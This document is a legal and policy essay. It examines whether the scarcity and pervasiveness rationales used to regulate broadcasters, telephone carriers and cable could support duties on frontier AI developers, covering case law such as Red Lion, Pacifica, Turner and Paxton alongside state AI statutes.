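# Which Rationales for Regulating Broadcasters, Telephone Companies and Platforms Could Justify Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

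## How the law has justified regulating communications companies

American communications law governs telephone companies, broadcasters, cable systems and, more lightly, internet services, and it treats them quite differently. A telephone company has to put through the calls of any paying customer, whatever they say, while a newspaper can refuse any article. A television station falls in between, because it chooses its own programmes but needs a government licence, which has come with conditions that no newspaper would have to accept. For more than a century, legislators and judges have defended these differences by pointing to distinctive features of each medium, such as a shortage of radio frequencies or a monopoly over the only wire into the house. Lawyers and policy writers now ask whether similar arguments could support rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

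A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Apart from people, these companies most need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run the models. *Governing the AI transition* (2026), an essay from the think tank Brookings on what AI policy can learn from telecommunications, describes the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing capacity, models and applications. Many developers sell access to a model but keep its trained parameters private. If a developer publishes the parameters, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it.

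Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "the highest capability of the day", and so far they have based it on training compute. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. California's duty to publish a report at release applies only to models that meet its definition, so it may not cover a model that leads the field. The legislature anticipated that the definitions might become outdated and required a state department to recommend updates every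 year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### From the telegraph to the platforms

Congress took its first large step toward regulating communications companies in June 1910, with the Mann-Elkins Act. The encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act* recounts how the law extended the powers of the Interstate Commerce Commission, until then mainly a railway regulator, to telephone, telegraph and cable companies. (Cable here meant telegraph cables, not cable television.) The amended text of the U.S. Congress' *The Interstate Commerce Act* made companies that sent messages across state lines, "whether wire or wireless", common carriers, which must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination.

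Broadcasting posed a different problem, because two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other. Somebody has to divide up the spectrum, and the Radio Act of 1927 gave the government that job. *The illusion of abundant communications and the ghost of Red Lion* (Burstein, 2022) separates the job into allocation, which reserves a band of frequencies for one use, and assignment, which gives a particular station the exclusive use of a frequency in a particular area.

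The Communications Act of 1934 put wire and radio communication under one agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but kept separate rules for each. Broadcasters held licences on condition that they served the public interest. Telephone carriers had to supply service on reasonable request, at "just and reasonable" rates, which they filed publicly and could not vary by private deal. The Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, accepted the carrier rules in exchange for its monopoly.

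Cable television did not fit either set of rules. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the earliest cable systems were built in the late 1940s to bring clear broadcast signals to remote and mountainous places. By 1992, Congress found, more than 60 percent of households with televisions subscribed to cable. Congress worried that cable operators would drop the local stations they had originally been set up to carry, because the two now competed for the same advertisers. It overrode a presidential veto to pass a "must-carry" rule, which required all but the smallest systems to reserve channels for local stations, up to a third of the total on larger systems.

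Four years later, Congress tried to end the monopoly in local telephone service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the old Bell companies to connect rivals to their networks and lease them individual parts, a practice called unbundling. The FCC followed up with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. According to Brookings, "scale won" over the next thirty years, and the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, has in key respects re-formed.

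The drafters of the 1996 Act gave the internet little thought. They divided services into two categories. A telecommunications service carries the user's information unchanged and has full carrier duties, while an information service stores or processes information and has hardly any. Broadband access can be argued to fit either category, and by Burstein's count the question had been litigated for almost two decades by 2022. Platforms such as Google and Facebook never received a regulatory regime of their own. Congress said in 1996 that it wanted internet services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In 2024 the Supreme Court treated selecting and shaping other people's posts into a curated product as a form of speech, and the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) places this alongside writing and publishing. A platform that curates a feed is therefore now legally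 closer to a newspaper than to a telephone company.

### Four rationales and the duties that came with them

A rationale here is the factual and legal reason a court accepts for placing duties on one kind of business that it would not accept for others. Communications law has relied mainly on four rationales.

The scarcity rationale applies to broadcasting, where usable frequencies are limited and the government has to turn some would-be speakers away. In 1943 the Supreme Court accepted that this made radio unlike other means of expression. Scarcity supported both the licensing system and the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and treat each side fairly. The Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969).

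Pervasiveness is also an argument for regulating broadcasting, but it concerns the audience rather than the number of channels. Programmes enter the home without warning, and children can hear them before a parent can turn them off. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) to allow limits on indecent broadcasts at hours when children are likely to be listening. Together, the two arguments help explain why the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* treats speech on radio and television separately from speech on cable or the internet.

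The legal basis for common carriage is less clear, and Burstein calls the definition of a common carrier notoriously difficult. The classic common carrier offered to serve the whole public and was a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the market at lower total cost than two or more. Telephone service fit this description because the wires and switches were expensive, adding a customer cost almost nothing, and each new customer made the network more useful to all the others. Common carriers had to serve everyone at reasonable rates, whatever their opinions. Burstein quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who gives the example that Verizon cannot cut off the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting number.

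An essential facility is something a monopolist controls that rivals need to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. The monopolist's duty is to its competitors, whereas common carriage protects customers in general. The unbundling rules of 1996 are the obvious example in communications. Must-carry is similar, because local stations had come to depend on the cable operator's wire.

### Why a rationale is needed at all

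Most business regulation needs no special justification. The Supreme Court once allowed price controls only on businesses "affected with a public interest", such as the grain warehouses in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), but it abandoned that category in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices. A legislature regulating an ordinary trade now needs only a rational basis, meaning a reason that a sensible person could hold. Congress could therefore require frontier developers to keep their data centres to a fire code without relying on an argument like the one about radio spectrum.

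A rule that burdens speech has to meet a harder test than mere rationality, because the First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is therefore about whether a given rule burdens speech at all.

A special justification also matters when an agency applies an old statute to a new business, because an agency has only the powers Congress gave it, and Congress tends to write those powers around the facts of its own day. Burstein recounts how a federal appeals court held that the FCC's general powers could not support "net neutrality" (equal treatment of internet traffic). The court later held that a provision of the 1996 Act gave the FCC some authority over broadband, but did not allow it to impose carrier-like duties on a service classified as an information service, whatever the policy case for those duties.

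The remaining trigger is property, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking in a New York law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. A rule forcing a developer to open its servers to outsiders or hand over a model's parameters would invite a similar claim. The strength of that claim is less clear, because renting out capacity at a fair price is very different from having equipment installed on one's building.

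### Three levels of scrutiny

When a law affects speech, whether it survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on the level of scrutiny the court applies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) summarizes the three levels. Laws that target protected speech because of what it communicates face strict scrutiny. Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, receive rational-basis review, which is also the ordinary test for economic regulation.

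Laws pass *rational basis* review very easily. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that required cable systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted some systems serving buildings under common ownership. Operators who wired separately owned buildings from a shared satellite dish objected that the distinction made no sense. The Court upheld it because "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" that could justify the distinction was enough, and nobody had to show that those facts had ever occurred. The Court suggested that the first operator to put a dish on a block could connect neighbouring buildings for the price of a few feet of cable, undercut later rivals and gain a monopoly. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but complained that such a test was "tantamount to no review at all".

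*Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important government interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The must-carry rule faced this test in *Turner* because it depended on how a programme reached viewers, not on the programme's message. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had important interests in preserving free local television and fair competition, but declined to uphold the rule on the existing record. Justice Kennedy, writing on this point for four justices, wanted proof that the harms were real and that the rule would relieve them directly and materially. The Court upheld must-carry in 1997, after the parties built a fuller record.

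*Strict scrutiny* requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government can rarely meet this standard. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a congressional ban on indecent commercial telephone messages, known as "dial-a-porn". The Court accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but found that there were narrower ways to keep them from reaching the messages. Although the messages travelled over a heavily regulated telephone network, this did not weaken the First Amendment protection of the people who recorded them.

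*Beach* and *Turner*, decided a year apart, both concerned cable television. In *Beach*, the Court upheld a statute on the basis of a monopoly that the justices had hypothesized. Because the statute in *Turner* affected speech, the Court required more evidence, and three years of congressional hearings on a monopoly that Congress had actually found were not yet enough.

The level of scrutiny can decide a case, and judges often disagree about which level to apply. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring certain websites with sexual material to verify visitors' ages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, the trial court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement unconstitutional, while the appeals court applied rational basis and found that it passed easily. The Supreme Court applied intermediate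 scrutiny and upheld it.

A rationale for regulation can help the government in two ways. It can lower the First Amendment standard a rule must meet, as scarcity did for broadcasting, or it can supply the evidence needed to meet the existing standard, as the cable bottleneck did for must-carry. The second is more realistic for a new industry. In *Turner*, the government argued that failures in the cable market justified applying the more lenient broadcast standard. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that an assertion of market dysfunction does not by itself justify a more lenient standard.

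### A test for borrowed rationales

The cases suggest a way to judge any attempt to carry one of the four rationales over to frontier AI. It has four questions:

1. What fact did the rationale rest on?
2. Is there a matching fact about frontier AI?
3. Which duty would follow from it?
4. Would the rule outlast a change in that fact?

The scarcity rationale for regulating broadcasters did not apply to cable. It rested on limited spectrum and interference, and cable had neither problem. By 1994 more than half of cable systems could carry 30 to 53 channels, and newer ones could carry hundreds. The more lenient constitutional standard that had protected the fairness doctrine therefore did not extend to cable. The bottleneck rationale did apply, because cable operators controlled the physical connection to the subscriber's television. Congress had found that most operators held a local monopoly,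 because of franchising rules and the cost of building a second system, and that most subscribers could not easily switch back to an antenna. The resulting duty was correspondingly narrow, requiring operators to carry local stations but not to balance opinions.

Many older rules have failed on the fourth question. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in the 1980s, and Burstein considers the factual premises of *Red Lion* largely undermined, although the decision formally remains good law. Must-carry is vulnerable for the same reason, since streaming lets viewers bypass the cable operator, which hardly anyone could do in 1992. Legal durability, a rule's ability to last, also depends on surviving a constitutional challenge and a change of administration.

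### Three sample rules

"Regulating AI" covers measures with little in common, and a rationale that supports one may not support another. The comparison therefore uses three specific rules as examples.

Under the **testing duty**, a developer must test a model for severe risks before release and report serious incidents. The closest law in force is California's SB 53, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) identifies as the first state law to regulate frontier developers directly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the State of California defines by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within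 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The testing duty is somewhat stricter than SB 53, which lets each large developer write its own framework and does not prescribe the tests.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and it is still pending. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements.

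The **access duty** requires a developer to sell access to its model to all lawful customers on equal terms. A Brookings essay proposes that an expert agency require fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access to essential inputs, including compute and models, before any company has abused its position. The requirement would be subject to national security and safety protections. That exception would matter a great deal, because a developer might have excellent reasons to discriminate by limiting a model with dangerous hacking skills to a few vetted customers.

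The **content duty** makes a developer limit or balance what its model says, to everyone or to minors. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is a narrow example. It covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Requiring chatbots to present both sides of political questions would go much further, and would in effect be a fairness doctrine for AI. Defenders of a rule about minors and sexual material could at least cite *Paxton*, but a rule about political balance would survive only if a court accepted for AI the kind of argument that the Supreme Court refused to extend even to cable in *Turner*.

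## Scarcity: from the radio spectrum to computing power

The scarcity rationale gave the government more power over speech than any of the other three, because the Supreme Court relied on it to let a federal agency make private companies broadcast views they disagreed with. The Court developed the argument in two decisions, in 1943 and 1969, and both start from the problem that nearby radio stations interfere with each other when they use the same frequency.

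### From interference to trusteeship

The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to hold a licence, but the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse one to prevent interference with other stations. This hardly mattered until broadcasting took off in 1921. The Secretary first put every station on one of two frequencies, then opened 96 channels. By November 1925 almost 600 stations filled all of them, and another 175 applicants were waiting. In 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that the Secretary also could not control a station's frequency, transmitting power or hours, and the Secretary stopped trying to regulate radio. Almost 200 new stations started over the next eight months on whatever frequencies they liked. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), usually called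 *NBC*.

The case concerned contracts between stations and the national networks. The FCC had announced that it would refuse licences to stations that signed certain restrictive contracts, such as one that penalized a station for cutting its own advertising prices. The networks argued that the agency's only role was to keep signals from interfering with one another.

Frankfurter reasoned that interference makes licensing necessary, but that a technical check cannot decide between two applicants for the same channel if both have the money and engineers to run a station. The FCC has to compare the service each would provide. He imagined a town with room for only two stations, where one owner gets both licences and broadcasts the same programme on each. Both signals are clear, but listeners have one programme instead of two. He concluded that the FCC had to consider what stations broadcast as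 well as whether it arrived clearly.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered the networks' free speech claim in a single paragraph. It reasoned that radio cannot accommodate everyone who wants to use it, so turning some people away under a public interest standard does not violate their right to speak. But it warned that the issue would have been "wholly different" if the agency had chosen among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

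*Red Lion* extended the argument from contracts to programmes. Under a fairness doctrine rule, the FCC had ordered a station to give the writer Fred Cook time to answer a personal attack. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. It imagined 100 people wanting licences when only 10 frequencies exist. All 100 would have the same First Amendment claim, so the ten who got licences would have no constitutional right to keep the other 90 off the air. The Court reasoned that the government could have split each broadcasting day among several users, and that requiring a licensee to give up some time for a reply was a milder form of sharing. It treated the licensee as a "proxy or fiduciary" (a trustee) for the community and put the interests of viewers and listeners before the broadcaster's.

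The broadcasters objected that scarcity was already ending. The Court looked at figures from August 1968, when stations and applicants in the ten largest markets had claimed every commercial channel on the established VHF television band and all but one of the 45 on the newer UHF band. Across the hundred largest markets, however, 84 UHF channels were still free. The Court did not think these free channels settled the matter, because existing stations had loyal audiences and network affiliations that a newcomer could not easily match. It described these advantages as "the fruit of a preferred position conferred by the Government".

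That phrase matters for AI, as does a footnote at the end of the opinion in which the Court declined to decide whether *economic* scarcity, where the market will support only a few stations, could justify the same rules.

Five years later the Court considered almost the same duty for newspapers. Florida required a paper that criticized a political candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge, with equal space and prominence. According to Princeton University's *Regulation of the Mass Media to Improve the Political Process*, the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials in 1972 against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, and refused to print a rebuttal. The Court struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). According to the extract in the University of Oregon's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*, the Court reasoned mainly that a newspaper is more than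 a conduit and that choosing what to print is an exercise of editorial judgment, whether the result is fair or unfair.

Supporters of the Florida law had argued that a few owners controlled the press and that starting a rival paper cost too much. Florida would have had a decent case if economic scarcity were enough to justify regulation, but it lost. This suggests that the decision in *Red Lion* depended largely on the fact that broadcasters need a government licence and newspapers do not.

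### Was scarcity ever the real reason?

The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the scarcity rationale in 1959. He pointed out that land, labour and capital are all scarce, in the sense that people want more of them than there is, but prices allocate them without the government having to do so. Coase proposed using prices to allocate frequencies too.

Trouillard (2024), in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, quotes this objection at length and adds that the Court confused scarcity with interference. Two people who try to sit in the same spot on a bench get in each other's way, however many benches the park has. Similarly, stations would need technical rules about who transmits where even if spectrum were unlimited, but those rules would give the government no reason to regulate the programmes.

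Coase's proposal also answers Frankfurter's question about the two equally qualified applicants, since the agency can sell the licence to the higher bidder. Congress has required auctions for new commercial radio and television licences since 1997, and the FCC has assigned other licences by lottery. ITIF, a technology think tank, cites both methods in its *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026) as proof that the government can ration frequencies without looking at what anyone says. Most academics had accepted the criticism long before. In *The Logic of Scarcity* (2002), Benjamin found it hard to name any economist or law professor who thought that scarcity justified treating spectrum differently from print.

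Most critics conclude that the rules on broadcasters' speech should go. Trouillard concludes that the Court must have had a better reason for upholding them, namely the legal privileges that the government gave to licensees. The government organized the market, chose the licensees and kept everyone else off their frequencies, so it could ask licensees to serve the public in return. This would help explain why the courts never held the licensing system or the fairness doctrine unconstitutional as the number of stations grew, and why the FCC itself chose to end the doctrine. Trouillard would apply the same bargain to online platforms, which would keep their statutory immunity for what users post only if they accepted public service duties.

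*Red Lion* partly supports this reading. The sentence that announces the holding relies on the government's role in allocating frequencies, but also on their scarcity and on the claims of people who could not otherwise get on the air. It is hard to see how the government's role alone could justify the holding. Newspapers also benefit from a legal privilege, copyright, and that would not have made Florida's reply law constitutional.

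### The doctrine in 2026

*Red Lion* still stands despite this criticism, and in 2026 the FCC began to rely on it again. In a notice of May 28, the FCC (2026) reminded broadcasters of their duty to serve the public interest and restated the scarcity argument, under which the government has to pick "a winner and a loser". The winners pay nothing for spectrum that brings in billions at auction, so the agency argued that they owe the public something in exchange. It distinguished broadcasting from cable and the internet, where the government does not choose who speaks. It also listed the actions it can take against a station that falls short, including fines, shortened licences and orders to apply early for renewal.

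A month earlier, the FCC had used the last of these against ABC, ordering the network's eight stations to file for renewal although none of their licences expires before 2028. The order officially concerns the FCC's rule against employment discrimination, but the agency said early renewal would also let it judge whether the stations had served the public interest. TechFreedom (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the proceeding, calls the employment issue a pretext for punishing ABC's coverage. It notes that, apart from an order to another company the day before, the FCC had not demanded early renewal since 1972. In March, FCC chairman Brendan Carr had warned that broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" would lose their licences unless they changed course.

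The National Association of Broadcasters (2026), the industry's main trade group, answered in July, in a related dispute over equal airtime for political candidates, that the facts behind *Red Lion* no longer hold. The country had 7,411 licensed broadcast stations in 1969 and 21,626 in March 2026. When the FCC auctioned 27 permits for full-power television stations in 2022, it sold only 18. The group also says that most broadcasters do not use the airwaves for free, because 92 percent of full-power television licensees had bought their licences at market prices by 2014, for about $50 billion in all.

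The station figures are not decisive, because the 2026 total includes low-power stations and the FCC created its low-power FM service only in 2000. Unsold permits do not prove much either, since the Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969 knowing that dozens of channels were idle. The stronger evidence is that online streaming now attracts more viewing than broadcast and cable television combined, so a licence no longer gives its holder anything like the influence over public debate that worried the Court.

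Defenders of the broadcasting rules reply more simply that the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. The United Church of Christ's media ministry and the advocacy group Public Knowledge made this point to the FCC. The Center for American Rights, which wants the agency to deny ABC's renewals, added that *Red Lion* was about scarce spectrum, not scarce information, so the number of websites is irrelevant. The National Association of Broadcasters concedes that lower courts must follow even outdated Supreme Court precedents, but it reads *Red Lion* as a ruling about the facts of 1969. In *Paxton*, the Court similarly declined to treat its early internet decisions as a complete guide to an internet of smartphones and streaming.

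Various critics have called for *Red Lion* to be overturned. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2009 that technology had "eviscerated" the decision's factual assumptions. In October 2026, Lisa Zycherman argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action* that any president can use the precedent to pressure broadcasters as long as it stands, and that earlier White Houses of both parties did so through the fairness doctrine. The ABC proceeding could become the test case for overturning it.

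Whether *Red Lion* survives may matter less for AI than it seems. The Court refused to extend the decision to cable and later, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), to the internet. A lower court would need a very good reason to extend it to AI models, which people mostly reach over the internet.

### What a scarcity argument for compute would look like

None of these courts, agencies or scholars applies the scarcity rationale to compute, so the argument has to be built from what they wrote. It depends heavily on what "scarcity" means.

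*Physical scarcity* means that nature limits the supply. Frequencies in a given area come close to this, but chips do not, because factories can make more of them. Computing also has no real equivalent of interference, since one company's data centre does not garble the training run in the next. Electricity is a better match, because a local grid can supply only so much power until somebody builds new lines or power stations, and a large data centre may use up what is available. But construction relieves the shortage, and until then a utility can charge more, as Coase would have suggested.

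*Market scarcity* means that demand exceeds supply, or that a few companies hold most of the supply. A developer with a brilliant design but a modest budget cannot buy enough compute to train a frontier model. In a footnote to *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court left open whether this kind of economic scarcity could justify regulation. The Court later struck down Florida's reply law in *Tornillo* despite a scarcity argument of this kind, and it rejected a similar argument about the cable market in *Turner*.

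*Allocated scarcity* means that the government decides who gets the resource. This is the strongest form of the scarcity argument for compute, particularly on Trouillard's reading, which does not require the resource to be naturally limited. A frontier developer needs chips, land and power on a scale that often involves public agencies. If an agency awards a site with a large power supply to one developer and turns down its rivals, the winner can train a better model, attract more customers and spend the revenue on more compute, so that its lead outlasts the original shortage. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court described the position of established broadcasters in much the same way, and allowed the government to impose obligations on them on behalf of the people it had turned away.

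This argument would work only if the government were choosing among developers and a developer it turned down had no real alternative. Broadcasting met the second condition because an applicant without a licence could not lawfully broadcast.

### Is the government the allocator?

*Chip export licences* are the most visible federal control over compute. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to access chips they could not import. This is government allocation, but it divides American technology between the United States and foreign users, not among American developers such as OpenAI and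 Anthropic. A company that trains its models in the United States for American customers may never need such a licence.

*Federal land* is closer to a broadcasting licence. An agency that leases a site to one developer excludes the others from it, and may well compare their plans before choosing. But the others can still build on private land. They may pay more or wait longer, which is a real disadvantage, but they are not legally banned from operating.

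*Grid connections* are harder to classify. The shortage can be severe, and a developer without power can't run its chips. But a utility or regional grid operator usually decides who gets connected, under rules that regulators approve, based on whether the network can carry the load and who applied first. No one holds a hearing on which developer would use the electricity in the public interest. If a state began to reserve scarce capacity for chosen AI projects, the comparison with *NBC* would be much stronger.

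*Public funding* creates a direct relationship between the government and the recipient, but it does little to exclude other companies, because those that fail to get a grant can still raise private money. Much of the funding also goes to other parts of the industry. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, subsidizes chip factories, which benefits AI developers only indirectly.

Together, these controls give the government considerable influence over where compute goes, but they do not let it control entry as it does in broadcasting. Federal law does not generally require a company to get a licence before it trains a model. A future government could introduce a fixed number of licences and then cite the resulting shortage as a reason to impose duties on the licensees.

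Benjamin offers the best argument against letting government-made scarcity justify lighter review. Writing about radio, Benjamin accepts *Red Lion* for the sake of argument, including its premise that the Court could be lenient because usable frequencies were naturally scarce. A government that keeps usable frequencies idle makes that scarcity worse and weakens its own case for leniency. It should therefore have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny, usually by showing that extra stations would cause real interference. By the same logic, a government that capped the number of frontier developers could not use the cap to justify lighter review of rules on what their models say. It would need an independent reason for the cap, such as a danger that grows with the number of developers, and the justification would then rest on that reason rather than on scarcity.

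### Conditions on public benefits

The government can attach conditions to its help even if the scarcity argument fails. It can write them into a lease, a grant or an export licence, and the company agrees to them by accepting. This looks like the bargain the FCC described in its May notice, but it rests on an actual transaction rather than a special constitutional status for the whole industry.

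Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not withhold a benefit because somebody exercises a constitutional right, even if nobody was entitled to the benefit. The National Association of Broadcasters uses this doctrine to argue that granting a station a free licence does not let the government control its speech. It compares broadcasters to marchers who need a permit to use a public street but can still choose their own slogans. ITIF cites *Matal v. Tam* (2017), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it could refuse to register disparaging trademarks because registration was a public benefit.

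Conditions closely tied to the purpose of the benefit are legally safer. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what a public programme pays for from conditions that try to control the recipient's speech outside the programme. An agency could probably require a developer to secure a data centre on federal land against theft and sabotage. Its legal position would be much weaker if it required the developer's chatbot to describe federal policy fairly.

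### The three sample rules

Scarcity gives almost no support to the *testing duty*. *Red Lion* allowed the government to make licensees share a limited resource with people who had none. Testing for severe risks does not share out a resource, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if chips were plentiful. Conditions on benefits suit this duty much better. A lease could oblige the developer to test every model it trains at the site and to report serious incidents there. A purely commercial condition would raise few free speech problems, although a requirement to publish the results might raise some. However, these conditions would not bind a developer that used private land and private money, and developers would go elsewhere if a condition was more burdensome than the benefit was worth.

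The *access duty* fits the scarcity rationale best, since *Red Lion* was about enforced sharing. But the scarce resource here is compute, and the access duty concerns finished models. For someone who could not get the chips to train a rival model, permission to buy answers from an existing one is a poor substitute. A closer parallel to *Red Lion* would be a duty to set aside part of a publicly supported data centre for outside researchers and smaller developers. An agency could reasonably make that duty a condition of a lease or grant, and the developer would remain free to decide what its own model says.

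*Red Lion* supported the *content duty* most directly in broadcasting, but this duty has the weakest prospects for AI. *Red Lion* could support a rule requiring chatbots to balance political views only if the government allocated compute as it allocates frequencies, which it does not. Writing the rule into a lease would not help, because the company would still be giving up control over its speech in exchange for a public benefit.

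The case for any duty based on a shortage weakens as supply grows, and chip supply can grow much faster than spectrum. A condition in a signed contract binds the company for the length of the agreement, even if compute becomes cheap. But it is more exposed to politics. A new administration can waive the condition or offer the next site on different terms, and if the company has to keep coming back for approval under a standard as loose as "the public interest", officials gain the kind of leverage that ABC now faces. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the conditions in the statute that authorizes the benefit and leaving the agency little discretion over renewal.

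## Pervasiveness: media that reach into the home

In the 1970s the FCC gave four reasons for holding broadcasters to stricter standards of decency than other speakers. The first three concerned the audience, and the last was spectrum scarcity. The Supreme Court also relied on concerns about the audience in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). An argument based on the audience seems at first to suit AI better than one based on scarcity, because it doesn't depend on how many developers there are or how many chips they can buy.

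### The Carlin broadcast

One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played "Filthy Words", a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about the words nobody could say on the air. A father heard it in his car with his young son. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation* recounts, he complained to the FCC about minors hearing such language. The FCC ruled that the broadcast was indecent, though not obscene, and put the ruling in the station's licence file without imposing a fine.

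The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling by five votes to four, on two grounds. One was that broadcasting had a "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life and brought offensive material into the home, where a person's right to be left alone outweighs the rights of an intruder. A warning at the start of a programme does not help somebody who tunes in halfway through. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that telling listeners to switch off was like telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow.

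The other ground was that children could easily listen to broadcasts, even those too young to read. A bookshop can refuse to sell a book to a child and still sell it to adults, but a radio station had no way to separate the two audiences.

The holding was much narrower than these grounds suggest. The FCC wanted to move such material to hours when few children were listening, and suggested that a programme with literary or political value might be acceptable late in the evening, after a warning. Stevens compared the broadcast to a nuisance, "like a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard", and left open whether an occasional swear word would justify any penalty. He also noted that the case did not involve "a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher". Such a conversation is more like a chatbot exchange than the broadcast monologue was. In a passage that only two other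 justices joined, he wrote that the First Amendment might have protected the monologue if the FCC had objected to its politics.

### How later cases confined *Pacifica*

Congress tried several times to protect children from indecent material on media other than broadcasting, and the Court usually found that those media were different from broadcasting. In *Sable*, the dial-a-porn case, the Court reasoned that callers have to dial the number, so they are not a captive audience and the message does not surprise them.

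*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) concerned a law that made it a crime to send minors indecent messages over the internet, or to display patently offensive ones where minors could see them. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that internet users seldom come across such material by accident, because they must take a series of deliberate steps to find it. The law also reached far beyond pornography. As the Court later summarized the decision, websites often had no effective way to exclude minors without also excluding adults, so the law suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to receive.

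Cable was a closer case. In *Denver Area* (1996), four justices relied on *Pacifica* when they voted to let cable operators refuse indecent programmes on channels they leased to others. But in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court struck down a law that required operators to scramble sex channels completely or show them only late at night. The law was aimed at "signal bleed", in which bits of picture or sound from scrambled channels leaked into homes that had not subscribed. The material was unwanted, it came into the home and children could see it. The Court nevertheless held that a less restrictive method was available, because a cable operator, unlike a broadcaster, can block a channel for a single household that asks. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked, but the Court refused to assume that well-informed parents would fail to act.

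### Age checks after *Paxton*

The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in *Paxton* for reasons that have little to do with *Pacifica*. The law requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for sites that fail to do so. At least 21 other states had similar laws when the Court decided the case in 2025.

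The U.S. Supreme Court started from *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), a case about a pornographic magazine sold to a 16-year-old. *Ginsberg* allows states to keep material that is obscene for minors away from them, even though adults have a right to it. The Court reasoned that the power to exclude minors includes the power to ask for proof of age. It said adults have no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is incidental and intermediate scrutiny applies. The Court distinguished *Sable*, *Reno* and *Playboy* because the laws in those cases kept the material from adults too.

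This argument depends on the type of material, so it covers a magazine on a shop counter as well as a website. Texas's power did not come from easy access, though Justice Clarence Thomas mentioned that smartphones have made pornography far easier for adolescents to reach than it was in 1997.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, wrote that the law should face strict scrutiny because it burdens adults' access to protected speech based on its content. She considered this enough to settle the matter, writing "Case closed" (quoted in Howe 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). The free speech group FIRE objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the majority invented a category of "partially protected speech".

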